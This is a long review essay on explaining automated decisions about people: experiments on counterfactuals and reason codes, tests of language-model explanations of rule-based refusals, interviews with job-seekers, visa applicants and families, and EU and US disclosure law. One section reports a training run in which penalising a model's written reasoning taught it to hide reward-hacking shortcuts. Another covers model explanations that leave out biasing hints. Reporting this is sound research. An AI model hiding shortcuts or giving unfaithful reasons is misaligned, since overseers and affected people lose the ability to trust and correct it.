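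Two further experiments tested possible improvements on reason codes. In one, with 100 people, bars showed how much each skill counted. The acceptance rate was 81.0%, compared with 79.2% for reason codes, a difference that could easily be chance, and the plans were slightly slower when the timetable caused problems. Some participants concentrated on the skill with the longest bar even when its courses came late. In the other, with 102 people, two counterfactuals led to more acceptances than reason codes, but again to slower plans when the timetable caused problems. This gives some support to Wachter and colleagues' view that several counterfactuals are often more useful than one.

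Upadhyay and colleagues deliberately studied recourse and not contestation, so the experiments cannot show which explanation would help someone challenge a mistake.

### What readers prefer

About three-quarters of the participants in the first internship experiment preferred counterfactuals, even though reason codes worked as well or better overall. In the second, 76% preferred the bars, which brought no clear benefit. A lender that asked customers which type of explanation they liked, and used that type, could easily choose the less useful one.

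In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) gave each of 698 people one of six written scenarios, including a loan refusal, a medical diagnosis and a film recommendation, and asked them to rank six explanations of the outcome by preference. Overall, people preferred an account of every factor, but for the loan refusal, the most popular explanations were a counterfactual and a comparison with someone who had got the loan.

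In the sample loan scenario, the applicant is a retired woman of 67 who wants to renovate her home. The counterfactual explanation was that the loan could have been granted to someone employed with a higher annual income. This is clear but not much use to a pensioner. It might also lead a lawyer to ask whether the bank was treating older people unfairly, but the rankings did not measure whether anyone noticed this possible unfairness.

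Some participants favoured explanations that matched what they already believed about loans. Of the comments on the loan scenario, 17 mentioned employment as a critical factor and 17 mentioned income. Such beliefs are often right, but a lender could exploit them by giving a plausible reason instead of the real one.

Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, studied explanations that begin with "even if". The loan applicant could be told, "Even if you paid off all your debt, you would still be refused," which would keep her from following the misleading reason code. People preferred a longer version that also named another factor behind the result, such as her low income, to explain why the change would make no difference. This finding is only about preference, and the longer explanation might not help her make a better plan.

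### Feeling fairly treated

Researchers also ask people whether a decision seems fair. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such studies and distinguishes informational fairness (whether people feel they got enough information) from procedural fairness (whether they approve of how the organisation reached the decision).

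One experiment in their review compared five kinds of written explanation, including one based on the results of an audit. The explanations generally improved understanding, but people's sense of fairness depended more on whether the decision was favourable than on the kind of explanation. Rasel and colleagues also report that people's sense of fairness depends partly on whether they can contest a decision and whether a human oversees it.

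In the university admissions experiment, none of the displays made people trust the algorithm more, even when they understood it better. One participant wanted to "sell my case to the admissions officer directly". Another thought an algorithm would miss exceptions. These participants wanted someone who could listen and change the decision, which is closer to Bovens's idea of a forum than to an explanation.

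However, someone can feel fairly treated when she has been treated unfairly, and the reverse. Suppose a lender refuses 100 people, 20 of them wrongly. These invented figures show how two explanations might affect complaints:

| What applicants receive | Total complaints | Complaints from people wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 | 6 |
| A reassuring explanation | 15 | 3 |
| An informative explanation | 20 | 15 |

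Both explanations reduce the number of complaints, and both might raise the average fairness rating. But the reassuring one also discourages half of the wrongly refused people who would have complained, while the informative one helps most of them see that they have a case. Researchers could not distinguish the two explanations by asking people only how fair the decision seemed. They would have to include decisions they know to be wrong and check whether people object to those more than to the others.

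The same problem affects studies of appeals. People may rate a process as fairer because it offers an appeal, without knowing whether the appeals office ever reverses a decision.

### Paid participants and refused applicants

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a paid volunteer, and none of the decisions concerned the volunteers themselves. They had some advantages over a real applicant, since they read instructions and, in most of the experiments, practised first. Researchers also removed people who did not pay attention, although an applicant who skims a lender's refusal letter still needs an explanation. Upadhyay and colleagues excluded 71 of the 373 people who completed their three experiments, and Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues excluded 141 of 839 for leaving answers blank or at their default settings.

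In other ways the volunteers had a harder time, or at least less reason to try. In the internship experiments, the largest bonus for a good plan was ten cents. Someone who has lost a loan or a benefit might spend weeks on the problem and ask friends for help, or might be too upset or busy to do anything. The experiments can't show which is more common.

The participants also lacked the applicant's knowledge of her own life, such as whether she missed a payment or whether an illness or a flood explains her bankruptcy. Freiesleben and colleagues count wrong data and overlooked facts among the best grounds for reversing a decision, and a stranger cannot identify either from the file. These experiments may therefore underestimate how well people could contest decisions about themselves, particularly if the lender let them see their records.

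Comparisons between explanations probably carry over to real life better than the scores themselves. If volunteers follow a counterfactual too closely when the rent money at stake is fictional, real applicants may well do so too, although their own circumstances would give them more reason to question it. Ratings of fairness probably carry over worst, because the reader loses nothing when someone else is refused. Interviews with people such as job seekers and visa applicants better show how a real decision feels, but they cannot compare explanations as cleanly as an experiment can.

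## Tests of explanations written by language models

A refused applicant who cannot afford a lawyer or a statistician can paste her refusal letter into a chatbot. The lender can also use a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to write the letter. Either way, the language model does some of the work of an expert intermediary at almost no cost.

A language model's explanation is easier to check if a formula or a set of written rules made the decision. The model then only has to put the result into words, and anyone with the rules can check the explanation against them. If the language model made the decision itself, there may be no rules to check against. *EvalxNLP* (2025) describes a toolkit for testing explanation methods, which avoids this problem by using a language model only to put SHAP and similar scores into sentences. The model is never used to give its own account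 of a decision, because that account might be unfaithful.

### A true reason that doesn't help

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how well language models explain decisions made by other systems. In one test case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact bars the family. Gemma-4-12B, a small model that anyone can download, received the rules and the application and explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit.

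That is true, and the explanation cites the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

The same gap could make a challenge to the decision fail. Suppose the agency has confused the family with another one, so its records of both the assets and the home are wrong. If the family is told only about the assets, it would get that figure corrected and still be refused because of the home.

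### When an explanation gives recourse

Arunkumar V calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if changing the facts it cites, but not what the person is asking for, can reverse the decision. For example, telling a student who wants one kind of grant to apply for another does not qualify.

Whether an explanation passes depends on how many independent reasons there are for the refusal. A reason here means a smallest set of facts that is enough for a refusal whatever else is true. The family has two:

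R₁ = {assets}, R₂ = {home}

A reason can also combine several facts. Under the food assistance rules, one reason is that the applicant is at least a half-time student and meets no student exemption. Changing either fact removes that reason.

Let C be the facts an explanation cites, leaving out any that define the request. The explanation is recourse-valid exactly when C shares at least one fact with every reason:

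C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

To see why, suppose C includes no fact from one of the reasons. Changing the cited facts then leaves that whole reason in place, and it is enough for a refusal. If C includes at least one fact from every reason, the facts outside C don't contain a complete reason. They aren't enough for a refusal, so some change to the cited facts must lead to approval. The family's explanation has C = {assets}, which includes no fact from R₂.

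The lender's formula works the same way. With an income of 30 and one missed payment, the applicant can score at most 45, even with no debt. With an income of 30 and debt of 40, she can score at most 43, even with a clean payment record. The two reasons for her refusal are therefore {income, missed payment} and {income, debt}. Income belongs to both, and an explanation that cites only income is recourse-valid, since she would pass at 64. "Debt too high" addresses only one of the reasons, so she would still be refused if she paid off all her debt.

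A single reason is enough only if it shares a fact with every other reason. This is rare in benefit rules, because each disqualifying condition usually disqualifies an applicant on its own. Arunkumar V checked every possible combination of facts in seven rule systems. In six of them, at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons had no single correct reason that was enough.

### How 20 language models did

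Four of the seven rule systems control access to files and software. The other three determine eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States. Arunkumar V drew 60 refusals from each system, 30 with several reasons and 30 with one, for a total of 420, and collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. Under the standard instruction, a model received the rules, the request and the decision, and had to write two to four sentences for an official log.

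Another language model then listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program calculated whether changing them could reverse the decision. When Arunkumar V listed the facts by hand for 200 explanations, the program's result was the same for 95% of them.

The table shows the average share of explanations that were recourse-valid.

| Independent reasons for the refusal | 11 small open models | The same models, asked for every rule | 4 open models that reason before answering | 5 commercial models |
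|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

On all the refusals sampled because they had several reasons, the small open models scored between 23% and 70%, and the commercial models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, scored between 92% and 99%. Much of the difference seems to come from reasoning before answering. Four open models scored between 40% and 77% without it and between 89% and 99% with it.

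A one-sentence request for every rule that caused the refusal also raised scores by 14 to 61 percentage points for each of the 14 open models that had scored below 90%. The explanations became longer, and most of the small models also cited more facts that had nothing to do with the refusal. Surprisingly, asking three small models to say exactly what the person would need to change made almost no difference. Those three did best, averaging 95%, when they were given a list of all the reasons, calculated from the rules. An agency that owns the rules can easily produce such a list.

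Small models may choose arbitrarily which reason to mention. In a separate test with invented security rules, Arunkumar V reversed the order of the rules, which never changed a decision. The share of Llama-3.1-8B's explanations that were recourse-valid rose from 32% to 65%.

About 70% of the possible food assistance refusals and 96% of the possible housing refusals have two or more reasons. Every combination of facts counts equally in these percentages, but real applicants may mostly fail on one condition. The percentages therefore don't show how often real applicants would receive a useless explanation.

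### Accuracy checks miss the problem

An agency might try to catch bad letters by checking that the reasons in them are true. One measure of how well such a check works is how often it scores an explanation that gives recourse higher than one that doesn't. A perfect check would do this every time, and random guessing would do it half the time.

One way to judge an explanation of a refusal is to check whether it cites a rule that really applied. For small models, this check picked out the better explanation 93% of the time when the refusal had one reason. Across all 20 models, it did so 49% of the time when the refusal had several reasons. Of the explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% still left the applicant refused.

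Arunkumar V also had three language models judge the explanations. When asked whether the reasons were true, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and they picked out the better explanation only 56% to 62% of the time. When asked instead whether the request would succeed if the person changed the facts in the explanation, GPT-6 Luna was right 97% of the time, and the other two were right 92% and 67% of the time.

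A regulator that samples refusal letters should therefore ask whether acting on them would work. It would still need the rules themselves to find out which judges it can rely on.

### A chatbot as the applicant's adviser

For decisions that follow written rules, these results weaken the objection that even an open system needs an expert to interpret it. When a refusal had two or three reasons, the better language models found nearly everything an applicant would need to change. They are also improving quickly, and in these tests a model's score closely followed its general ability.

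The models need to see the rules, though. Gemma-4-31B, the best of the open models, scored 97% with the rules and 58% without them. On the housing cases, its score fell from 100% to 15%. An applicant who gives a chatbot only her refusal letter is closer to the test without the rules. Even if few people can read the rules themselves, publishing them is much more useful when anyone can ask a capable model to read them.

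Recourse validity is also a lenient standard, because an explanation meets it if some change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation never says which. Arunkumar V had 13 models write explanations for the applicant instead of for a log, then applied the changes they suggested. Depending on the model, 37% to 95% of explanations were recourse-valid, though the suggestions worked as written for only 8% to 56%. The models were told only to explain why the request failed, so some explanations may have offered no advice. But when three small models were asked directly for advice, their suggestions worked only 17% to 21% of the time.

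Some applicants need to hear that they can do nothing to reverse a refusal. For example, certain criminal convictions lead to a lifetime ban on public housing. If every possible combination is again counted equally, applicants could do nothing to reverse 86% of the housing refusals with several reasons, or 45% of those for food assistance. The study did not test whether language models tell applicants when they cannot reverse a refusal.

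The study used six language models as readers in place of affected people, and the models chose which facts they would change. When shown only one reason for a refusal, they chose changes that addressed every reason in 1% to 4% of trials, compared with 11% to 96% when shown all the reasons. Arunkumar V warns that these results are not evidence about how people read explanations. Upadhyay and colleagues tested people, but not on refusals with several independent reasons.

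People may also pass on a chatbot's mistakes. Arunkumar V cites a 2026 study by Gosciak and colleagues in which caseworkers followed a chatbot's answers to questions about food assistance. An applicant who checks a chatbot's answer with a caseworker could therefore get another answer from the same chatbot.

### Charts turned into sentences

Written rules are fairly easy to explain. Many models produce only a score, and the charts that explain such scores confused even practitioners surveyed by Kaur and colleagues. A language model can at least explain in words what the numbers mean.

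In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts from seven scenarios, including credit risk and heart attacks. Each person saw every chart twice, once alone and once with text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, and half saw the versions with text first. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I understand how the model works" averaged 3.61 without the text and 3.96 with it. Trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose most among people with the least experience of such charts.

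*ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Lay readers found SHAP charts easier to understand with generated text, and easier still when the text was about their context. Experts gained little from the added context. Some participants valued getting the explanation in their own language, which a human adviser may not be able to offer.

Both studies measured how well people felt they understood. This feeling is weak evidence of understanding, as the overconfident practitioners in the census experiment showed. Truss and colleagues calculate that nearly all the extra trust came through this feeling, but people rated both their trust and their understanding themselves.

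The language model also did more than translate the chart into text, since its instructions were to present the chart as a tool for supporting decisions and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. One explanation of a heatmap stated that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. People might well trust a prediction more after reading that, whether or not they understood the heatmap. The participants also weren't typical lay readers, since 59% said they used explainable AI tools at least weekly.

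The evidence is better for systems that answer questions. Truss and colleagues cite TalkToModel, which lets people question a model in ordinary language, as a conversational system that improved performance on objective tasks. Cheng and colleagues also found a benefit from interaction.

A clearly worded summary of the chart still lacks whatever the chart leaves out, and it will repeat any slant that comes from the lender's choice of baseline.

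### Language models that explain their own decisions

If the lender replaced its formula with a language model that reads each application, decides, and writes a reason, that reason might have little to do with what produced the decision. According to research by Agarwal and colleagues (2024), cited by Arunkumar V, developers' efforts to make these explanations plausible make them somewhat less faithful.

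Researchers can test a language model's explanations by adding something to the input and checking whether the explanations mention it. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 applications. A tester resubmits them with a note that the branch manager dislikes the applicant, and the model approves only 40. If the refusals rarely mention the manager, the explanations are leaving out something that affected the decisions. Arunkumar V cites two studies, by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), in which models' written reasoning left out hints and biasing details that had influenced their answers.

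Other tests start from the reasons the language model gives. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether those reasons alone would lead the model to the same answer and found that mostly they would not. In another test, researchers ask the model what change to the input would have altered its decision, then make that change. Mayne and colleagues (2025) found that the suggested changes often failed to alter the decision or were much larger than necessary. Kalyvas and colleagues (2026) found that larger models did better, so this weakness may shrink.

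Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) argue that most of these tests measure whether a model is consistent with itself rather than what happened inside it. Independent reasons are a problem for these tests too, because if each reason is enough to produce the answer, changing only one leaves the answer the same and makes a true reason look false.

For an affected person, consistency may matter more than what happened inside the model. For example, a tester can look for sex discrimination by submitting the same application many times as a man's and many times as a woman's. An auditor with access to the model could run this test, but an applicant who has only a decision letter could not.

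### Penalties for what a model writes

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for bad behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally applied a penalty to this reasoning during training. The penalty was meant to discourage models from getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

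According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Vincent Cheng (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

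This was a small training run that did not contribute to any released model, and the tasks were not decisions about people. But a lender could easily create similar pressure by training a language model to write refusal letters and marking down every letter that mentions the applicant's postcode. The model might learn to leave the postcode out of its letters while still relying on it. Google could detect unmentioned shortcuts because it had the solutions as well as the reasoning. Someone would have to submit applications that differ only in postcode and compare the decisions to detect the lender's problem.

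## Interviews and field studies with affected people

In most experiments on explanations, researchers decide what people get to see. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let people ask for what they wanted to know. They interviewed 24 people in Vienna with little or no experience of AI, recruited mainly through a job agency and a housing complex for retirees. Fifteen were people the AI systems in the study might affect: current and former job-seekers, retirees and retirees' relatives. The other nine were job counsellors, care workers and a doctor, who might have to use the systems.

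### Voting on two systems

Half of the participants considered an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. A private company built it for Austria's public employment service, which never put it into regular use. It would have sorted job-seekers into groups with high, medium or low chances, with less help for the high group and a referral to another facility for more support for the low group. The other half considered a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls and records how they sleep, move and eat.

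Each participant voted on whether to adopt the system, as if in a small referendum. Before voting, they could question a researcher in person for half an hour. After 15 minutes, they also received a list of questions from AI developers and designers.

Participants asked nearly 400 questions, and the subjects depended heavily on the system.

| Subject of the question | Employment algorithm | Wristband |
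|---|---|---|
| Which facts about a person the system uses | 28 | 3 |
| How it would affect relations between people | 13 | 1 |
| How the institution would introduce it | 13 | 6 |
| What it can do | 4 | 30 |
| How to operate it | 1 | 30 |

Another 18 questions were about the intentions behind the system, and most concerned the employment algorithm. One counsellor asked, "What is the benefit for society?" Schmude and colleagues conclude that people who saw high risks wanted to know why an institution would use the system, while people who saw low risks asked how it worked.

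The difference may have as much to do with the systems themselves as with their risks. Participants who considered the wristband mostly thought it had low risks and high benefits, and 11 of the 12 voted for it. Only five of the 11 who voted on the employment algorithm supported it. But someone who might wear a wristband has a practical reason to ask whether she can shower with it, whether or not she thinks it is safe.

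Questions about intentions still matter because a description of the model cannot answer them. A SHAP chart might show how much a job-seeker's age lowered her score, but not why the employment service wanted to score her. If she asks why, she is asking for what Bovens calls a justification. Schmude and colleagues point out that institutions often make such choices in private, so even an honest researcher may not know the answer.

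### More confidence, patchy understanding

Before asking any questions, only four of the 24 participants said they did not understand the system well. One retiree's idea of it came from media reports about AI, watched at night when unable to sleep.

After the questions and the vote, nine people were more confident in their decision, but only four rated their understanding higher than before, and six rated it lower. "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it," one job-seeker said. A lower rating can be a sign of progress if someone has discovered how much she doesn't know. One counsellor at first favoured the employment algorithm, then decided it was not ready and voted against it. Schmude and colleagues did not test what people had understood, so it isn't clear how many of the others had made similar progress.

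Several people felt they were missing something but could not say what, so they didn't know what to ask. Some wanted to rely on someone else's judgement, and one job-seeker asked whether the researcher would have voted yes. Another had little interest in understanding a system that seemed to serve the job agency's interests rather than the job-seeker's.

A plain answer could be very effective, though. One counsellor asked what the input "regional labour market" meant. The researcher explained that it was meant to show how many jobs were available but also stood in for where a person lived. The counsellor called this "quite discriminatory". The counsellor felt held back by a lack of mathematical knowledge, but didn't need any to question the use of people's addresses. This is some evidence against the objection that an open model needs an expert to interpret it, although the counsellor did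 need someone to explain what the input meant.

*On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, an earlier study by the same team, compared three ways of explaining the employment algorithm to 30 people, five of them job-seekers. The participants followed a fictional woman called Hannah through a flowchart of the process. A third read comments on the chart, a third heard a researcher explain it and could interrupt with questions, and a third clicked through an interactive version.

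People who read the comments had the most trouble. A car mechanic found it easier when someone explained things in person, because "then I can also ask until I get it". Of the 20 people in the other two groups, only one would have preferred text. The group that talked to a researcher showed more signs of understanding, such as relating the algorithm to their own lives, but they also spoke more, which gave the researchers more chances to find such signs. Nobody could look back at the explanation while answering questions, whereas someone who receives a refusal letter can reread it.

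All 30 participants could give at least a basic opinion on whether the algorithm was fair, but some gave little reason for it. The mechanic thought one classification was fair because he had been "of the same opinion".

### A transparent model in Canada's visa system

In both Austrian studies, a researcher was there to answer questions. Visa applicants often have nobody to ask but one another.

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), uses a model to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note*, the department began with online applications from China and India in 2018 and added a model for all other countries in January 2022.

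According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the system picks out routine applications, such as those from people Canada has approved in the past ten years. It automatically finds these applicants eligible. An officer then checks whether anything else, such as a criminal record, bars them from entering, and makes the final decision. Officers assess the other applications themselves. The system never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal.

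*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the official account of this system with what applicants wrote about it online. In the official account, reviewers from Canada's National Research Council praised the model, a decision tree, for its transparency and called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear". They also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept decision trees because they are easier to explain. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes the department's if-then rules as easy to understand for "those reviewing the tools", a group that does not include applicants.

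In January 2022, the department published an algorithmic impact assessment of the system. This is a standard questionnaire that Canadian government bodies use to rate the risks of automated decisions. It has 65 questions about risk, only nine of which ask for a written explanation, and 41 about measures to reduce risk. The answers put the system at the second of four levels, "moderate" impact. The department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system automates only positive decisions.

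Das and colleagues find that the assessment gives little detail on which facts about an applicant the tree uses or how it sorts applications by complexity. The assessment mentions bias tests, audit trails and records of overrides, but repeatedly notes that such material is not public. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) dates the outside review to 2018, a year before Canada introduced its directive on automated decisions, and warns that the review does not cover everything in the directive. The reviewers also cannot have examined the model that the department introduced for most of the world four years after the review.

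### What applicants worked out for themselves

Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts dated June 2021 to September 2025 from five Reddit communities on Canadian immigration. Software sorted the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers then read the roughly 160 posts (about 5%) in the three topics specific to this type of visa.

One person wrote about a friend who was refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The refusal letter said that his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". He had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay, and the writer asked, "Is this not enough?"

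Other people replied to such posts, recommending proof of property, a letter from an employer approving the leave, and not mentioning any wish to settle in Canada. Some wondered whether a US visa would speed things up, or whether a family should apply together. An Afghan living in Kuwait asked how much money his bank account should show. Researchers use the term "folk theories" for such informal accounts of how a system makes decisions, which people put together from their own experience and other people's stories.

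Some of these theories were probably partly right. IRCC's template, *Refusal letter*, lists factors that an officer may consider, including money, the reason for the trip, and ties to work and family. The officer adds standard tick-box reasons below the list. So applicants could learn that money mattered, but not how much would have been enough or which of their documents had failed to convince the officer. Nobody outside the department could test their other theories, such as the one about US visas, without knowing what the tree and the officers took into account.

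Das and colleagues worry that folk theories help people with common problems more than those with unusual ones. They also suggest that some applicants may misrepresent their circumstances to fit what they think officers want, which would give officers more to check and delay everyone else. Both effects are plausible, but the posts cannot show how often they occur.

Many applicants also tried to predict how long they would wait. One reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390, while another had just received a decision after 270. A pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused visas wanted them in Canada to support her around the birth. She was afraid that another refusal would hurt their chances later, and asked whether to apply for a special visa for parents now or wait until the following year. Das and colleagues argue that the official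 rating of "little to no impact" leaves out the burden waiting puts on people like her.

### Was the obstacle the model or the letter?

The letter was probably the main obstacle for the man with the layover. An officer refused him, and according to the impact assessment, officers are not told the sorting rules or the results of the system's analysis. If the department had published the whole decision tree, he could have learned why his application went to an officer for a full assessment, but not why the officer thought 1,500 dollars was too little for a four-hour layover.

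The model can still affect who gets refused. Suppose officers would find 20 of every 100 applicants with a certain income ineligible. If the tree automatically marks applicants who have visited Canada before as eligible, most of them avoid an officer's judgement of their eligibility, while all first-time applicants with the same income face it. First-time applicants then have a higher risk of refusal, although the system has refused nobody. There may be good reasons for treating the two groups differently, but applicants can't question the rule unless they know about it. Das and colleagues note that the assessment mentions bias testing by gender but contains little about nationality, which many applicants thought was important.

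Another tool may have contributed to the vague letters. Since 2018, the department has used a spreadsheet program called Chinook to summarise applications for officers. Immigration lawyers complained that officers sometimes relied on the summaries without reading the full file, and that the refusals seemed generic. The department replies that Chinook is not AI and does not make decisions. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists an impact assessment as "in progress" for a tool that fits Chinook's description, while the sorting model, which never refuses anyone, already has a published assessment.

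The department has since changed its letters. According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals*, most refused applicants for temporary visas have received a note from the deciding officer since 29 July 2025, and most refused applicants for permanent residence since 26 May 2026. The Reddit collection ends eight weeks after the first change, too soon to show what difference the notes made. If applicants now guess less about why officers refused them, that would support the view that the letter was the main problem. Philipp Reichert of the University of British Columbia welcomed the notes but told The PIE News that their implementation "remains to be seen" (*Canada*, 2025).

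Even a clear note does not get a refusal reversed. The template letter tells applicants that the case is closed and that any new information requires a new application and another fee. It suggests reapplying only if their situation has changed substantially or they have significant new information. The template thus gives advice about recourse but does not mention contestation. To contest a refusal, an applicant can ask the Federal Court for permission to have it reviewed. The department may remove sensitive parts of an officer's note, but the court can request the complete reasons and check what is missing. The court, which can question the officer, therefore receives the fullest explanation, but few people would seek a review when the refusal concerns only a four-hour layover.

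### Families under child welfare models

Unlike visa applicants, parents under investigation by a child welfare agency have not chosen to apply for anything, and the agency may take their children away. Some agencies use models to estimate the risk that a child will be removed or maltreated in the future. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops in the United States with 83 people, including families involved with these agencies, agency staff and service providers. The researchers found that participants were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they already distrusted the child welfare system.

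Brown and colleagues recommend more transparency and better communication, but their workshops also showed how disclosure can go wrong. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) describes how participants reacted to the idea of offering young mothers support such as home visits. They approved of the offer, but they considered it a threat to tell a mother that women like her had a one-in-five chance of losing their child, and a bigger threat if the chance was four in five. They completely opposed mentioning a statistical tool to her at all.

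If an agency kept quiet about its model for this reason, it would spare the mother some distress, but she couldn't dispute a risk score she had never heard of. The participants may also have objected to the tool itself more than to hearing about it. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) is a separate study based on similar workshops with 35 people who were affected by the system or worked in it. Some participants proposed alternatives that used little or no technology, rather than a better explanation.

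For *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) interviewed 12 Black parents affected by a predictive model that New York City's child welfare agency uses. She spoke to each parent three times and examined over 1,200 pages of documents about the model. It does not use race as an input, but it does use postcode, earlier use of services and case history, which Washington argues carry racial inequality into the predictions.

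The parents could not see the decisions the agency based on risk, but they told Washington they felt the effects in the services they had to attend and in how caseworkers treated them. Several said coming to the agency's attention had moved them up the queue for public housing. Others described coercive investigations, some of which had put victims of domestic violence in more danger.

These accounts are important evidence of what parents went through, but weaker evidence of what the model did. A parent required to attend a course may not know whether the requirement came from a risk score, a caseworker or a judge. Visa applicants also struggled to tell whether software, an officer or a backlog had delayed them. Telling people whether a model played any part in their case could help a little.

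### What people asked for, and what happened next

People in these studies often asked about things that no description of a model could tell them. One Austrian job-seeker wanted to see the results of any analysis and asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?" A counsellor asked how to correct mistakes. But only four of the nearly 400 questions in the Vienna interviews were about who was responsible for deploying the system. People may not think to ask who is responsible until something has gone wrong.

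A British survey experiment suggests that such concerns extend beyond people who agree to long interviews. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people descriptions of public services in taxation, welfare and bail. Descriptions of efficient AI raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Trust and sense of control both fell sharply when a description emphasised that people could not understand the AI's decisions, could not challenge them, or could not easily return to the old system. The services were imaginary, so the experiment shows what people expect to mind but doesn't show what they do after a refusal.

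People also tended to ask others for help. The Vienna participants mentioned relatives, job agency staff and the researcher, and the visa applicants asked strangers. Schmude and colleagues suggest working with the civil society organisations that already advise people on money and legal problems. Their advisers could see many refusals from the same institution and notice a pattern that no single applicant would. They could also help people who sense that something is missing but do not know what to ask.

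None of these researchers followed a decision to see whether anyone got it changed. The Vienna participants voted on systems that had made no decisions about them. Das and colleagues could not check whether the visa refusals described on Reddit were wrong without the case files, and people who get a visa without trouble have less reason to post.

Researchers could study how Canada's new notes affect outcomes for refused applicants. Moosapeta (2025) reports in *Refused applicants will now get more transparency from IRCC* that when the department introduced the notes, applicants who had used its new online portal did not receive one. For a time, then, some refused applicants got an officer's reasons and others got only the standard letter. Researchers with access to the records could compare how many in each group later obtained a visa or won in court. They would have to allow for other differences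 between users of the two application systems.

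## What the law requires and what organisations disclose

Visa applicants on Reddit had to guess at what their refusal letters left out. People refused a loan are in a better position, at least legally, because American and European law requires lenders to tell them something about the decision. These laws differ in whom they protect and how much they require organisations to disclose. An applicant may still not get a useful answer, either because the lender broke the law or because the law doesn't require one.

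### Four duties to explain

For over half a century, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) explains that a lender that turns someone down must send an adverse action notice, a letter that states specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids the lender to leave out any factor that was a principal reason and requires it to "disclose the actual reasons for denial". The paper treats four reasons as the legal maximum, although the official commentary on the regulation states only that a longer list is unlikely to help. Neither the statutes nor the regulation defines a principal reason precisely, so two honest lenders with different baselines can name different reasons.

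The EU's Court of Justice cited two relevant articles of the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about her. If it does, she is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to learn the significance and expected consequences of the processing. This right covers at least the decisions described in Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person must be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

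Górski regards Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive as the central provision for credit scoring. It has applied since 20 November 2026. If a lender's credit check involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The borrower can also give the lender their own view and ask it to review the assessment and the decision. The rules are too new for anyone to have studied how lenders follow them.

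The Directive also sets a standard she can check the explanation against. Article 18(3) requires a lender to base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other economic circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate. Górski mentions research on scoring people by their social networks. A borrower who learned that her lender did this could argue that her social network is not one of her economic circumstances.

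Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by such a decision can get "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

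| Duty | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | A lender refuses credit | The specific principal reasons |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision has a significant effect | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit check involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, and a review if she asks for one |
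| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision rests on the output of a listed high-risk system and has a significant harmful effect | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

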